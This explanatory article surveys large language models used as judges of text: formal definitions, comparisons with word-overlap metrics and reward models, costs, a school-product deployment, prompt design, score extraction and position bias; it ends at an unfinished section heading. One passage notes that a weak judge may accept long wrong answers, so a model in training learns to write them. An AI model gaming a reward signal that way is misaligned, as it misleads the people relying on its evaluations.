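# Large language models as judges of text: what they are, why they are used, and how far the claims for them hold

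## What is an LLM judge?

An LLM judge is a large language model used to grade, label or compare text, most often the answers of other AI systems. Developers use them to rank chatbots, to check products before release and to produce scores for training new models. The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge".

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical case. Two chatbots answered a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market (the money supply increases). The user then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. Assistant A listed three nearly identical items: an increase in the money supply, the same increase with a lower discount rate, and both again. Assistant B wrote a few sentences each on interest rates, inflation and employment. The researchers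 showed both conversations to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and asked which assistant had answered better. GPT-4 preferred B, whose answer it called relevant and accurate. It wrote that A's answer was incorrect and repetitive, and that A should improve by giving clear and accurate examples.

GPT-4's choice of B was reasonable, and most people would probably choose B too, but its fluent explanation called the answer accurate despite an error. Assistant B said that when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, mortgages, car loans and credit cards may become more expensive. For mortgages at least, the evidence points the other way. Bauer (2012), in *Fed Asset Buying and Private Borrowing Rates*, found that the Federal Reserve's large bond purchases after 2008 lowered both mortgage rates and corporate bond yields.

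A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. The prompt is the text that a person or another program gives it, and the response is the text it writes back. From here on, "response" always means the text being judged. Assistant A was LLaMA-13B, which had no further training after learning to predict text. Assistant B was Vicuna-13B, which Zheng and colleagues made by training LLaMA-13B on high-quality conversations.

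GPT-4 is the same general kind of program, and only its prompt made it a judge. Zheng and colleagues' default prompt for comparing two answers instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They ask for a short explanation, followed by a single letter: A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model turned into a judge by instructions alone. Researchers also build trained judges, which are models trained further for judging.

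### The formal definition

In a survey of the field, Haitao Li, Qian Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, write every judgement of this sort as a single function. They use the letter E twice, once for the function and once for the explanation. With the function renamed J, their definition reads:

$$(Y, E, F) = J(T, C, X, R)$$

The four symbols in the right-hand brackets go into the judge and the three on the left come out.

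| Symbol | What it stands for | In the Federal Reserve example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Type of evaluation: one response, a pair or a list | A pair |
| C | Criteria: the qualities to assess | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and so on, as in the default prompt |
| X | The item under judgement | The two assistants' conversations |
| R | Reference answer (optional) | None |
| Y | Result, or verdict | B is better |
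| E | Explanation of the verdict | A is repetitive and lacks clear examples; B gives three |
| F | Feedback: advice on improving the item | A should give relevant, clear and accurate examples |

The formula has no separate term for the user's question, although a judge can hardly assess helpfulness without it. It is simplest to treat the question as part of X. Haitao Li and colleagues allow J to be several models that vote or debate, or a group of people and models that share the work.

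The criteria C can be almost anything that can be stated in a sentence. The survey sorts them into language quality (fluency, grammar, coherence), content accuracy, and task-specific standards, such as whether a summary covers every key point. The criteria become a rubric when the prompt also describes what earns each score.

The verdict is the only part of a judge's output that is always of interest. It may be a number, a ranking, a label or a short qualitative assessment. In their survey, Haitao Li and colleagues say that a judge can return "various combinations" of verdict, explanation and feedback, depending on what the user wants. Explanation and feedback are easy to confuse, since GPT-4 produced both in one paragraph, but an explanation gives the reasons for the verdict, while feedback suggests how to improve the draft. Li and colleagues think feedback requires a more capable model,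 because the judge has to propose a fix as well as find the fault.

### Ways of judging

In pointwise judging, the model rates one response on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, gives a template for scoring a response with a whole number from 1 to 10 that reflects its helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise judging, the model picks the better of two responses, such as the more coherent of two summaries of the same news article. In listwise judging, it ranks a whole set, such as twenty search results by relevance to a query.

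If *n* systems answer the same question, pointwise judging takes *n* verdicts and pairwise judging takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer 80 questions, which makes 480 conversations to score or 1,200 pairs to compare. The advantages of pairwise judging can justify the extra work. Zheng and colleagues warn that a pointwise judge may miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to drift more than relative choices when someone replaces the judge model.

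Scores can be converted into pairwise choices by treating the higher-scoring response as the winner, and enough pairwise choices make a ranking, but these conversions can fail. Haitao Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give one response a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it sees them side by side. It may also prefer response A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's pointwise scores into pairwise choices and compared these with the choices GPT-4 made directly. The two sets matched in 95 to 97% of cases excluding ties, and in 70% including them. GPT-4 therefore seldom reversed its choice of winner between the two methods, but it often declared a tie under only one of them.

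All of these procedures can run with or without a reference answer, which the judge compares with the answer it is assessing. A judge might rate how naturally a conversation flows without a reference, but use a worked solution to check a student's sum. SimpleQA, a widely used factual test, includes a reference. Its grading template gives the judge the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer, and the judge decides whether the two answers match. A reference is most useful where the judge may lack the relevant facts. It also ties the judge to whatever the reference contains, which suits a question with one right answer better than a request for a poem.

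### Where the definitions differ

Two other surveys from 2024 define the same practice with less in the formula. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write

$$E \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here *x* is the input under judgement and C is its context, usually the prompt template and any earlier dialogue. The symbol ⊕ means that the two go into the model together, in whatever order the designer chooses. P stands for the probabilities by which the language model picks each next word, and E is the evaluation that results. This version stays close to the machinery: a verdict is text that the model generates like any other text, and the user then has to extract a score or a choice from it. Dawei Li, Bohan Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, are briefer still:

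$$R = J(C_1, \ldots, C_n)$$

Each C is now a candidate response and R is the result, which can be a score, a ranking or a selection. (The letter C thus means criteria in one survey, context in another and candidates in a third, so formulas from this literature do not transfer without their legends.)

Neither of these definitions requires an explanation. Gu and colleagues accept a score, a choice, a label or a sentence as the output, and one of the pairwise templates they reprint includes the instruction "You do not need to explain the reason." Haitao Li and colleagues give the explanation its own symbol but also make it optional. A system that returns only "B" is therefore an LLM judge under all three definitions, and any advantage of written reasons applies only to judges that are asked to write them.

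The surveys also differ on what counts as a judge. Gu and colleagues allow images and video as inputs, and they list critics, verifiers and reward models among the roles a judge can play. Dawei Li and colleagues include small models trained only to spot unsafe content. Defining a judge more narrowly, as a large language model that scores, labels or compares texts against stated criteria, is more useful for testing claims about accuracy and explanation.

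None of the three formulas above requires the verdict to be right, so a model that picked A or B at random would satisfy them. To address this, Gu and colleagues added a second formula, which surrounds the basic judge with checks and constraints so that its output is consistent, hard to manipulate and in line with human judgement. This formula defines a reliable judge, and whether a particular judge meets that definition has to be measured.

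### Judges and their neighbours

Unlike some other tools that grade text or code, an LLM judge can work without a reference answer and can follow instructions to assess a particular quality, such as tact. Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, for example, only count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference answer.

A program that runs tests is a stricter and narrower grader than an LLM judge. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, a proposed fix passes only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that already passed still do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes such code-based graders as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Model-based graders handle open-ended work better, but they cost more than code and can give different verdicts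 on the same input. Evaluations often combine the two. In one of Anthropic's examples, an AI agent has to fix a security hole that lets users log in with an empty password. Automated tests check that the system now rejects empty passwords, and an LLM judge uses a rubric to grade the quality of the code, which tests can't settle.

A safety classifier sorts prompts or responses into categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". A general-purpose model that does this by following a written policy is an LLM judge with a short list of permitted verdicts. A small model can instead be trained to do it on labelled examples of harmful text. The policy is then largely implicit in the training data, so changing it may require retraining. Dawei Li and colleagues count both kinds of model as judges. Under the narrower definition, the general-purpose model clearly qualifies and the small model is a borderline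 case.

The reward model is the closest relative of the LLM judge and the one most often confused with it. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes the classic reward model as a function that takes a question and a response and returns a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which one is known to be preferable, so that it learns to give that one the higher number. They then use its scores to train another model. It usually gives no reasons, and its criteria are whatever the preference data contained. A prompted judge gets its criteria from the prompt each time it is used, so its owner can change them by editing the prompt.

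Since about 2023, LLM judges and reward models have become more alike. Researchers now build generative reward models, which write a critique before they give a score or a choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces these models back to LLM judges, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats the LLM judge as the most common kind of generative reward model. In the experiments of *EnGRICH* (2026), seven versions of such a model each receive a question with two responses, write a critique and end with A or B, as GPT-4 did with the Federal Reserve answers.

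Traffic runs in the other direction as well, with judges doing a reward model's job. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a rubric assigns a weight *w* to each criterion. The judge answers True or False for one criterion at a time, and the response earns *w* for a True and nothing for a False:

$$r = w \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the judge answers True}]$$

The model in training then learns to produce responses that receive higher rewards. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study in which GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, used the SimpleQA template to grade a model's factual answers in both testing and training. During training, each correct answer received a reward of 1 and any other answer received 0. The researchers caution that a weaker judge may accept very long wrong answers as correct, in which case the model in training learns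 to write them.

These cases suggest that "reward model" describes a system's purpose, which is to supply a training signal, while "LLM judge" describes how a system reaches a verdict. One system can fit both descriptions. The distinction still matters when interpreting results, because a classic reward model that outputs only a number cannot support claims about written explanations, and one with fixed criteria provides little evidence of how well criteria given in writing carry over to new tasks.

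All of these tools are still measured against human raters. Zheng and colleagues introduced GPT-4 as a "surrogate for humans" because they wanted to know people's preferences, which were slow and costly to collect. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, published a best-practice document called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. In it, the Network notes that an LLM often does the grading in automated tests, and advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

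### How to measure a match, and what to test

Two common measures for validating an LLM judge against humans are raw agreement and correlation. Raw agreement is the share of items to which the judge and the human give the same label. If a judge picks the same response as a person in 80 of 100 pairs, their raw agreement is 80%. Correlation measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with human scores, from −1 (they move in opposite directions) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (they move together perfectly).

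Correlation with human scores can be high even when raw agreement is low. For example, a judge that scores every response exactly one point higher than people do has perfect correlation with them but zero raw agreement. Raw agreement also depends on the number of possible verdicts. Random guessing between A and B matches a human choice half the time, but only a third of the time if a tie is also an option. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

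The case for LLM judges rests on three claims, which Haitao Li and colleagues state at the start of their survey. The first, effectiveness, is that the judge's verdicts match those people would give. The second, cross-task generalisation, is that because the criteria are in plain language, one judge can assess summaries, legal answers and computer code, and stay accurate on kinds of text and criteria on which nobody has checked it. The third, "interpretability in the form of natural language", is that the judge can explain its verdict in words; the term doesn't refer here to the study of a model's internal workings. This claim holds in full only if the reasons the judge gives are the ones that led to the verdict.

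## Why did researchers and companies start using LLM judges?

Before 2023, researchers graded machine-written text mainly by using a formula to count the words it shared with a reference answer, or by paying people to read it. The formulas cost almost nothing but ignored meaning. People understood the text, but they were slow and expensive, and they often disagreed. LLM judges seemed to offer assessments close to a human reader's at a price close to a formula's.

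### Counting shared words

The best-known formulas are BLEU, which dates from 2002 and began in machine translation, and ROUGE, which followed in 2004 for summaries. ROUGE-1, the simplest version of ROUGE, is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the response. BLEU starts from the response instead. It takes the response's single words and its runs of two, three and four words, and finds what share of each also occurs in the reference. If those four shares are *p*₁ to *p*₄, then

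$$\text{BLEU} = b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where *b* is a penalty for responses shorter than the reference. It equals 1 when the lengths match.

Suppose the reference is "The manager moved the meeting to Friday because she was ill." One response states the same facts in different words, and another copies the sentence but gets the day wrong. All three sentences have eleven words.

| Response | Words shared | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
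|---|---|---|---|
| The boss felt sick, so she rescheduled our discussion for Friday. | 3 of 11 | 0.27 | 0 |
| The manager moved the meeting to Monday because she was ill. | 10 of 11 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The correct paraphrase gets a BLEU score of zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. The wrong sentence loses little under either formula because "Friday" counts no more than "the". Extra reference answers would raise the paraphrase's score, but the formulas would still barely penalize the wrong day. More references also help little with a request such as "write a travel blog post about Hawaii", which has countless good answers.

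The formulas do better on averages than on single texts. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) reports the correlation between ROUGE-1 scores and human ratings in *SummEval*, a collection of machine-written news summaries. For individual summaries, the correlation ranged from 0.11 for fluency to 0.33 for relevance. For whole summarisation systems, ranked by their average scores, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, presumably because many of the errors cancel out. ROUGE could therefore help a researcher choose between two systems, but it was a poor guide to the quality of a particular summary.

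### The trouble with human ratings

*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) compares the cost and speed of human and model ratings. The researchers hired three certified English teachers to rate 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The teachers scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance to the writing prompt. Paying one teacher to rate 200 stories cost $140, and getting the results took over a week, including recruitment. The best model available to the researchers through OpenAI's paid interface did the same work in a few hours for less than $5.

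The teachers also often disagreed with each other. On the human-written stories, all three gave the same score 27% of the time for cohesion, 20.5% for grammar, 9.5% for likability and 8% for relevance. Three people picking scores at random would match 4% of the time. Exact agreement is a strict test, since two 4s and a 5 count as a failure. But Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was also low, between 0.05 and 0.33.

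Cheaper raters were not a reliable substitute for experts. Chiang and Lee cite earlier work in which crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk could not tell GPT-2's stories from human ones, although English teachers clearly preferred the human ones. Human studies are also difficult to repeat, because the same people may not be available, and if they are, they have already seen the material. The teachers said they needed time to settle on a standard, so a story's score may have depended partly on when they read it.

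### From BERTScore to MT-Bench

Researchers first tried to improve the formulas. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact word matches with similarity of meaning. They used BERT, an earlier language model, to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word and its context. *QAScore* (2022) sets out the calculation. Each of the *m* words in the response, with vector *q*ᵢ, is paired with the reference word whose vector *r*ⱼ is most similar, and the similarities are averaged:

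$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\; q_i^{\top} r_j$$

The same calculation from the reference's side gives a second number, *R*, and the final score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The closeness of "boss" to "manager" now raises the score. But "Monday" and "Friday" appear in similar contexts, so the sentence with the wrong day would probably still score well. Zhang and colleagues tested the metric on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems and reported that it correlated better with human judgement than existing metrics did. BLEURT, a metric from 2020, goes further by using a BERT-based model trained to predict human ratings.

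These metrics still needed a reference answer, human ratings to learn from, or both. In *GPTScore* (February 2023), Fu, Ng and colleagues objected that this made it slow and costly to meet each new evaluation need. They instead described the desired quality in a sentence, such as whether the text is well written and grammatical, and derived a score from the probability a language model assigned to the text. They claimed that this let users evaluate whatever they wanted without annotated examples. They tested the idea with 19 models on 37 datasets, which covered 22 qualities and four tasks: dialogue, summarisation, translation and turning tables of data into prose.

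This is an early form of the claim that one judge can serve many tasks. The experiments also showed that the choice of judge matters. OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-003 on human feedback, yet it did worse than the older text-davinci-001 in most settings.

Others simply asked a chatbot for a score. In March 2023, *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* reported that ChatGPT beat ROUGE and BERTScore by a wide margin on one collection of news summaries. On another collection, RealSumm, one version of the ChatGPT judge had a correlation of 0.195 with human scores, compared with 0.498 for ROUGE-1. RealSumm's human scores reflect how much of a reference summary's content the new summary covers, which is close to what ROUGE measures. This similarity may explain much of the gap.

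Later that month, *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) reported a correlation of 0.514 between GPT-4's scores and human ratings of summaries, well ahead of all earlier methods. The four ROUGE-1 figures given above for individual summaries average 0.19. The paper presented LLM judges as suitable for new tasks without human-written references, but warned that they might favour text written by other language models.

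Chiang and Lee submitted their paper to a conference in January, and it appeared in May. They describe themselves as the first to propose the idea. They gave four models the same instructions as the teachers. The two strongest, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, rated the human-written stories higher, as the teachers did, but the two weaker models did not rate either kind of story clearly higher. Chiang and Lee claimed that LLM judges are cheap and fast, that their ratings are easier to reproduce, that one story's score does not affect the next, and that people need not read violent or hateful text. They advised against using LLM judges where factual knowledge matters. They recommended using them for quick checks during development and keeping human evaluation, especially just before a system's release.

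In June 2023 Zheng and colleagues gave the practice its usual name and a prominent benchmark, MT-Bench. They showed that existing tests missed something users care about. When they trained a small LLaMA model on about 3,000 selected conversations, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, although people strongly prefer models with this kind of training. MT-Bench consists of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups, on topics from creative writing to mathematics. With GPT-4 as the judge, the same training raised the model's MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. Because that result depends on how well GPT-4 judges, the researchers also collected thousands of human votes to compare with GPT-4's verdicts.

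Zheng and colleagues named "scalability" and "explainability" as the two key benefits of LLM judges. They used "scalability" to mean that less human work allows larger benchmarks and faster development. They illustrated "explainability" with GPT-4's verdict on the two Federal Reserve answers.

Eighteen months later the emphasis had changed. Haitao Li and colleagues still mention savings of time and money in the introduction to their survey, but their abstract makes only the three claims described earlier: effectiveness, generalisation and interpretability. Effectiveness, previously a condition for using a judge at all, was now the first advantage listed. Generalisation is close to what Fu and colleagues had claimed for GPTScore, and interpretability is another word for explainability. The abstract doesn't mention scalability, perhaps because few people doubted it by then. Unlike a claim about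 cost, which a price list can support, the three claims in the abstract need experiments.

### What one evaluation costs

The price list is easy to check. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and recorded what each model's provider charged in April 2026. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Two of the models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost $2 per million input tokens. If the instructions, the question and both answers come to 1,500 tokens, then judging every pair once costs

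$$2{,}391 \times 1{,}500 \times \frac{\$2}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$7$$

Careful users have the judge read each pair twice, once with the answers in each order, which raises the cost to about $14. A single pass would cost about 54 cents with the cheapest models on the list, at 15 cents per million tokens, and about $18 with the most expensive, at $5. These figures exclude the cost of the judge's output, which is negligible for a one-letter verdict. At an assumed $8 per million output tokens, a 250-token explanation for every pair would add about $5.

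Zheng and colleagues paid their human raters, mostly graduate students, $20 for judging 20 questions, or around $35 an hour. Raters voted twice on each question, once on the first answers and once on the follow-ups, so a vote cost about 50 cents. At that rate, one human vote on each of the 2,391 pairs would take about 34 hours and cost about $1,200, roughly 170 times the price of a single pass by the $2 model.

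In practice the saving is smaller, because someone has to check the judge against human votes. Votes on just 200 pairs would cost $100, many times the total cost of running the judge. But a developer can reuse those votes each time the system under test changes, whereas evaluation by humans alone requires paying for a full set of new votes.

### Who uses LLM judges, and for what

Researchers still use LLM judges for benchmarks with open-ended answers. Norman and colleagues list several that followed MT-Bench, including AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, and WildBench, which draws its questions from real users. For the same reasons, people also use judges in specialist fields. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the medical literature, found that research on them grew rapidly over two years and covered decision support for clinicians, medical question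 answering and medical education. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a study of how development teams work with experts, gives reasons similar to those given in 2023: BLEU and ROUGE miss the qualities that matter in a particular field, and human evaluation is hard to scale and sustain.

AI laboratories began using models' verdicts in training before the name "LLM-as-a-judge" caught on. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model choose the less harmful of two responses according to a written principle. They trained a preference model on many such choices, then used its scores to train a chatbot. More recent systems use rubric-based rewards like those described in the previous section.

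Judges also help select the text that models learn from, but there is so much of it that cost becomes a problem again. At the prices above, reading a 1,500-token document costs 0.3 cents, so reading a billion would cost $3 million. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a less expensive method. Meta's researchers wrote down their quality requirements and asked an earlier model, Llama 2, whether sample web documents met them. They then trained a much smaller and faster model on Llama 2's answers and used it to score the full collection.

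Companies also use judges to check products. The best available adoption figure comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people who build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Among agents in production or pilot use, 52% had an LLM judge in their evaluation, 74% had people checking the output and 42% had rule-based checks. Only 31 respondents answered this question, so the 52% represents about 16 systems. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%, and this sample was not random because the researchers recruited largely through their own events and professional networks. Norman and colleagues point to hundreds of documented deployments, so the practice is common, but that count doesn't show what share of companies have adopted it.

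In addition to their survey, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, and every team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. Typically, the judge gives each response a confidence score. Experts then review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones to check for problems the judge missed.

### The MagicSchool case

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners and chatbots for students. Its products handle millions of messages a month, far more than its staff could read. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses LLM judges to look for rare failures. Each of 21 judges looks for one kind of failure, such as false factual claims, excessive praise or language too advanced for a student's grade. The judge returns a pass or fail with a written reason, and human analysts review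 the fails to decide whether the product needs to change. A separate system handles urgent safety alerts.

The judges raised far too many false alarms. Over six months they made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures, but a second model did not confirm 94% of those failures. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to spend time establishing that the product had not become worse. The early hope that LLM ratings would be easy to reproduce therefore holds only while the model stays the same.

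False alarms are a bigger problem when real failures are rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad, and a judge catches every bad response but wrongly fails 1% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 responses, it will flag about eleven, only one of which is bad. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 9%, even though it judges about 99% of the responses correctly.

Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes. They ran most of the judges up to five times on the same response and raised an alert only if the response failed every time. They picked the best of several models for each judge. They also rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear and serious failures counted. For example, the old rubric for excessive praise could fail a response just for containing three phrases of praise close together, which caught ordinary encouragement from a good teacher. The new rubric also requires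 the praise to be unmistakably excessive and to dominate the response.

The team tested the changes on 2,482 artificial cases. The original judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct (0.6% precision). The revised judges raised 88, of which 43 were correct (49% precision), so they found more real failures and gave analysts about a fiftieth as much to read. They also caught all 570 cases in a separate set of deliberately blatant failures, some of which the original judges had missed.

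The improvement is probably real, since the number of flags fell so sharply, but the exact figures are less certain. The team adjusted the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure them, and it checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand. It also did not measure how many moderate failures now go unflagged under the stricter standard for raising an alert.

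The work took two data scientists, one of them a former teacher, and two senior engineers, with analysts reviewing some of the test cases. It did not succeed for five further judges, which had the broader task of checking whether a response had followed its instructions. Those instructions could be long and differed from one conversation to the next. Even the best versions of these judges flagged between 2% and 21% of the test cases, too many to be useful. Rohlfs and colleagues concluded that it would be better to decide which instructions matter most and build a separate judge for each.

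## How does a judge turn a text into a verdict?

Every LLM judge runs inside an ordinary computer program that assembles the prompt, sends it to the model and extracts the verdict from the reply. Choices at each of these steps can change the verdict, even when the model and the text being judged stay the same.

### The prompt

A judge prompt usually sets out the task, the criteria, a rubric, the response and the format of the reply. Here is an invented example that asks for a pointwise score:

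```
You are grading an answer written for a ten-year-old.

Criteria: accuracy and clarity.

Rubric:
5 - correct, easy to follow and complete
4 - correct and easy to follow, but missing one useful detail
3 - correct, but hard to follow or missing several details
2 - partly wrong
1 - mostly wrong or off the topic

Question: Why does the Moon change shape?

--- start of response ---
The Moon doesn't really change shape. The Sun always lights
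up half of it. As the Moon travels around the Earth, we see
more or less of the lit half.
--- end of response ---

First explain your assessment in two or three sentences.
Then write "Score:" and a whole number from 1 to 5.
```

A plausible reply, also invented, would be:

```
The response correctly explains that the Sun lights half of
the Moon and that our view of that half changes. The words
are simple enough for a ten-year-old. It does not mention
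that the cycle takes about a month.
Score: 4
```

Most of this prompt is a fixed template. The program inserts a new question and response into it each time. The lines around the response help the model tell it apart from the instructions.

Layout matters more when the judge assesses a conversation. Zheng and colleagues first gave GPT-4 each round of a conversation in a separate prompt, but the model had trouble finding the assistant's earlier answer. Putting the complete conversations into one prompt greatly reduced the problem.

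The model can also write part of its own prompt. For G-Eval, Liu and colleagues gave the model a task and a criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary, and had it list the steps a grader should follow. The first steps were to identify the article's main topic and key points, then check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order. The researchers added this list to the prompt for every summary. The steps helped only slightly. Without them, GPT-4's average correlation with human ratings fell from 0.514 to 0.500.

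### The reply

The model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁ to *y*ₘ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

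Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A setting called temperature controls how often the less probable tokens come up. In the Moon example, the token after "Score:" is almost certain to be a digit, and that digit is the verdict.

The program then has to find the verdict in the text. Gu and colleagues note that a judge asked for a number may write "low relevance" instead, so a program that searches for digits finds nothing. They recommend strict output formats such as JSON, in which each piece of information has a labelled field. Zheng and colleagues told their judges to put the verdict in double square brackets, which rarely occur in ordinary prose. In one of their tests, GPT-3.5 still broke the format 2.5% of the time, while GPT-4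 never did.

Newer models seldom give verdicts that cannot be read. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, collected labels from nine of them and found the verdict unreadable in fewer than one case in 1,000. Kohli gave those cases an arbitrary label so that the failures would not favour any one answer.

### Three ways to get a score

The simplest method is to read the number the model writes. It works with any chatbot, but it produces many ties. Liu and colleagues found that models usually give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, and that one number, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominates.

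G-Eval reduces ties by using the probabilities behind the number. It multiplies each possible score *s* by its probability *p*(*s*) and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{s} s \cdot p(s)$$

Suppose that after "Score:" the model gives 3 a probability of 0.2, 4 a probability of 0.5 and 5 a probability of 0.3. The weighted score is

$$3 \times 0.2 + 4 \times 0.5 + 5 \times 0.3 = 4.1$$

Another response might have the same most likely score but a different spread:

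| | *p*(3) | *p*(4) | *p*(5) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Second response | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.7 |

Both responses receive a 4, but their weighted scores differ because the model's next most likely score was 5 for the first and 3 for the second.

This extra information is often useful. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Victor Wang, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi, 2025) tested judges on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. On a nine-point scale, the two responses' most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and in 35% with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. In those tied pairs, the weighted score favoured the better response 72% and 69% of the time respectively, where guessing would give 50%. On a 99-point scale, GPT-4o's most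 likely scores still tied in 20% of pairs. Across all the paper's tests, which included pairwise judging, the weighted method was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

The probabilities can be hard to obtain. GPT-4 did not provide them in 2023, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each prompt and used the share of replies that gave each score as an estimate of its probability. Other interfaces return only the few most probable tokens. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes a method that uses the top five. The method finds where the score appears in the reply, keeps the tokens that are valid scores, treats any missing score as having zero probability, and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

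Without rescaling, the score comes out too low. If the model in the example had put 10% of its probability on a word such as "The", the sum would fall from 4.1 to 3.69, although the response would be no worse.

The method also works on longer scales. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses it with GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 100. If the judge assigns a 60% probability to 30 and a 40% probability to 40, the score is 34.

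GPTScore, the early method of Fu and colleagues, doesn't ask for a verdict at all. The prompt instructs the model to write a good text, for example a fluent and grammatical summary of an article. The program then supplies the summary under judgement as if the model had written it, and measures how probable the model finds each token. For a response with tokens *h*₁ to *h*ₘ, the score is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

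$$\text{GPTScore} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(h_t \mid h_1, \ldots, h_{t-1}, T)$$

*T* is the prompt, which contains the task, the definition of the quality and any source text. If the tokens in a three-token response have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the response's score is about −1.07. A score closer to zero is better. The score is an average rather than a sum so that long responses don't score worse simply because they have more tokens.

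GPTScore assumes that a model following the instruction is more likely to write a good text than a bad one. This seems reasonable for fluency but less so for originality or accuracy, since original phrases are improbable almost by definition and common misconceptions may be quite probable. GPTScore also gives no explanation for its scores, because the model doesn't write any text.

### Judging a pair in both orders

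When judges compare two responses, they often show position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna to a question about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred whichever answer came first and called it more detailed. When GPT-3.5's answer was first, GPT-4 noted that it covered dress code and language. When the order was reversed, it praised Vicuna's advice on forms of address and eye contact.

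The usual remedy is to run the comparison twice, swapping the responses the second time. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, a response wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and conflicting results count as a tie. The two etiquette answers therefore tie. Another option is to run each comparison only once, choosing the order at random for each pair. Individual verdicts may then be wrong, but the bias should roughly cancel out over many pairs.

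Treating every conflict as a tie discards information about how strongly the judge preferred each response. Yidong Wang, Yunze Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, instead add up the probabilities of each outcome across the two orders. In this invented example, the judge's choice changes with the order:

| | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B shown first | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
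| Sum | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Zheng and colleagues' rule gives a tie, while the sums make A the winner.

### From choices to a ranking

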